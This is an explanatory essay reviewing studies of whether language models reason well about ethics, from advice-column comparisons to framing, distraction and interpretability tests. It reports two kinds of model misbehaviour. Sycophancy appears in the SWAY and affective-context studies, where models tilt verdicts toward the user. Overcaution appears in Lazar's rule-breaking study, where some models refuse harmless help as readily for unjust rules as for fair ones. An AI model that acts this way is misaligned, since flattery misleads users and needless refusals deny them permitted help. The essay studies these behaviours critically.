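The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times Magazine column. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 people recruited online rate his advice and advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. Another team, which included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School,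 compared Appiah's advice with advice from the older GPT-4. Students, ethics experts and 100 online raters saw no significant difference in value between the two.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long, serious thought. His objection applies most clearly to Dillion's online raters, whose scores measure how good the advice seemed to them. The advice's style may also have influenced their scores. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study that tried to prevent this by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before it answered twenty of his readers' dilemmas.

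Terwiesch says that GPT-4 was trained on many of Appiah's earlier columns, though not his answers to the dilemmas in the test, and had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". A student who has read a wise columnist for years might also learn to imitate the columnist, and gain some moral knowledge by doing so. But the ratings can't show whether a student has learned what matters or only how the columnist sounds. Researchers have mostly used other tests for later models.

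### Burying the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues suspected that moral judgement looks easier than it is when a story's writer has already selected the relevant facts, as people do when they write to an advice column. For example, "Leo read his neighbour's private letters" leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the state of the plants, and the word "private" hints at what he did wrong. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

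In the first experiment, the models and 22 members of the public responded to twelve short stories from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 raters compared pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them. No model's responses were rated significantly worse than the human ones on any of the five tasks, and four models were rated better at finding the relevant features. On that task, raters would prefer GPT-4o's response to the human one an estimated 58 percent of the time. The human responses were better than average, because the researchers had picked the best one for each story.

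The second experiment used twelve new stories, with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant features. Claude's estimated chance of beating the human response fell from about 53 percent to 41 percent. The other three models did about as well as the public, and so did professional philosophers, who took part only in this experiment.

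The irrelevant detail may not explain the whole drop. The models' training data could have included the first twelve stories but not the second twelve, and different people rated the two sets. Twelve stories about personal dilemmas are also a small sample of moral problems. Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, when all six models were already out of date.

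### What newer models can do

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, by some of the same researchers, tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories, first in a plain version and then with distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional anecdote or an unrelated conversation. Software then scored how similar in meaning the lists were. The average similarity between lists for the plain and distracting versions of a story ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories. A very small model from 2024 often scored no higher on two versions of the same story than the larger models did on unrelated stories, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

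The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. This suggests that newer models are much less easily distracted. It doesn't show that they now beat people at the task Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, because nobody compared them with people on these stories. According to the paper, a model could also score well by giving vague, all-purpose lists.

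Another disagreement concerns MoReBench, a test for which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. Strong models' answers met only about 60 to 75 percent of the criteria, weighted by importance. But the philosophers hadn't written answers themselves, so nobody knew how well a philosopher would do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria written by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 percent, respectively, of the content of the philosophers' criteria.

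However, a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, covered 86 percent, although its own analyses had scored only 54. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. Another possibility is that listing considerations that might matter is easy, while working out what follows from them in a particular case is much harder.

Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria that it judged too specific by MoReBench's own rules. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71 to 89 percent. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but general criteria are also easier to meet, and AI models did both the rewriting and the grading. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right reasons.

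The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, *Discerning What Matters* and *A Scalable Approach*, reviewed the newer results in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* in July 2026. He concludes that the ability to reason well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable", but he is less confident that models' judgements about different cases fit together.

One study Lazar describes gave models pairs of statements and asked which they preferred. If a model prefers saving ten people to saving five, it should also choose saving ten at least as often as saving five when each is compared with a third option. The researchers built 100 series of seven steps like this. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent for coherence, and a base model scored 10 percent. Lazar had expected the best models to do better.

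In another study, users asked for harmless help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's models refused about as often as they did when the rules deserved respect, while xAI's Grok often helped in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing the two. Lazar blames how companies train the models rather than a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may be able to explain why a rule is unjust and still treat it as binding. That would make it less clear that the explanation expresses anything like a belief.

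### Would it have said something else?

The order in which philosophers read two stories can change their verdicts, and equally irrelevant things can change a model's. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, for example about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. Some questions were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run driver. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, was on average more than 30 percent less likely to choose the right action in easy cases. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, hardly changed its judgements of other people, though unpleasant stories made it slightly less likely to choose the right action itself. *A Scalable Approach* used the same stories on its eight newer models, but it measured which features the models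 listed, not the verdicts they reached.

The form of the question can affect models' verdicts more than distractions do. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models accounts of personal quarrels and asked who was at fault. When the models had to give a verdict first and explain it afterwards, they blamed the person telling the story 38 percent of the time. When they could reply freely, they did so only 9 percent of the time, and tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. Asking for the explanation before the verdict also changed some verdicts. Even GPT-4.1, the steadiest of the four, changed 56 percent of its verdicts across three alternatives to the original format. Some of these changes were from a verdict to no verdict, which is less worrying than a change from guilty to innocent.

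Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on similar quarrels and found that all of them agreed with a verdict more when the question's wording favoured it than when the wording opposed it. Claude Sonnet was the least affected and Mistral the most. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The models' judgements of the same actions were more agreeable or less committed when they were replying to a user than when they were evaluating the actions independently.

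A person might also reassure a friend that he did nothing wrong while privately thinking he did. So these models might have a stable judgement but give a polite reply instead of stating it. This would not help Leo if he asked a model about the letters, because he would see only the polite reply.

Changing a verdict when someone disagrees is not always a fault. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studied how eight models revised their views on dilemmas with no agreed answer, and treated sycophancy as part of a broader process of updating beliefs. If conciliationists are right, a model should become less confident when a well-informed, careful person disagrees with it. But this doesn't justify moving towards Nora's view when she is asking and towards Paul's when he is, because who is asking is not evidence of which of them is the better judge.

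### Looking inside a model

Researchers can study the calculations that produce a model's replies instead of relying on the replies themselves. A model converts each sentence into long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict what comes next. A linear probe is a simple test of whether these numbers contain a particular kind of information. To build a probe for betrayal, researchers collect sentences about betrayal and similar sentences about something else, and record the model's numbers for each. They then look for a set of weights, one for each number, that makes the weighted total high for the sentences about betrayal and low for the others. If the weights also sort new sentences correctly, the model's numbers contain information about betrayal.

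In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built probes for six moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The main tests used two small base models from the OLMo family, with a larger one as a check. The similarity between the six probes' weights would have been close to 1 if the models had only a general signal for morality, and close to 0 if they treated the categories as unrelated. It averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.01 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the six categories as distinct but related, and calls this a precondition for moral reasoning.

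A probe shows that researchers can read information from a model's internal numbers, which is far from showing that the model has moral knowledge. The model may not use that information to reach its verdicts. The information is also about a sentence's topic, not about what is right, so similar probes might work just as well on a model trained only on slaveholders' writings.

To find out what a model uses to reach an answer, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this with attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones, in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They gave each model pairs of phrases that differed in a word or two, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking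 the child, and asked it to complete "is morally" after each phrase. They then copied a head's output from one phrase to the other to measure how much that head affected the verdict. In each model, they picked out the ten heads that seemed most specific to morality.

Those heads might respond to moral matters in particular, to every kind of evaluation, or just to the word "morally". Liga and colleagues tested them on 227 pairs of phrases, including pairs about good manners, prudence, beauty and evidence, with and without "morally" in the prompt. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study had checked what each pair was about. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other evaluative pairs when the prompt included "morally", and a slightly smaller share on moral pairs when it didn't. So the models also use the heads that looked moral to judge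 whether someone was rude or careless.

The ten heads do affect the models' moral verdicts. In 400 other scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39 percent, while removing ten heads at random reduced it by only 1 to 3 percent. Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns in a model's numbers that another program extracts. Features that seemed to detect morality mostly detected the word "morally".

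This is a good reason to distrust any claim to have found a "moral" component that wasn't tested on other norms. But it is only weak evidence against moral knowledge in models, because people may also judge theft and rudeness with one general ability, though psychologists disagree about whether they do. The models could also tell the standards apart. When asked what kind of matter a phrase raised, they favoured the same standard as the human checkers 81 to 92 percent of the time.

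All 14 models are small by current standards. The methods require access to a model's internal numbers, and companies seldom give outsiders this access to their most capable models. It is therefore unclear whether the most capable models work the same way.

### Truth, good grounds and luck

A test can show that a model's verdicts are true only where we already know the right verdicts. In Leo's case, agreement with people is good evidence that a model's verdict is true, since almost everyone is right about private letters. None of the grading methods can show whether a model's verdict on executions is true.

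There is now better evidence about whether models have good grounds for their verdicts. The models from early 2026 can usually list what matters in a written case, even when it contains distractions. But to have good grounds, a model must also base its verdict on those things. Liga and colleagues' method could help test this by changing how a model represents the neighbour's permission and checking whether its verdict on Leo changes. So far they have used the method on small models and mostly on short phrases.

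The evidence is worst for models, at least those of 2025, on freedom from luck. Suppose a student asks GPT-5 about Leo and hears that he acted wrongly. If it would have excused Leo had he been the one asking, she may have been lucky in how she put the question. A model's verdicts may be safe when someone asks neutrally but not when one of the parties asks. None of these studies tested the newer models released since, but the student can run a small test herself. She can tell the story once as Leo and once as his neighbour, in separate conversations, keeping the facts the same. If the verdicts conflict, she shouldn't rely on either. If they agree, she has ruled out one way the model could easily have misled her.
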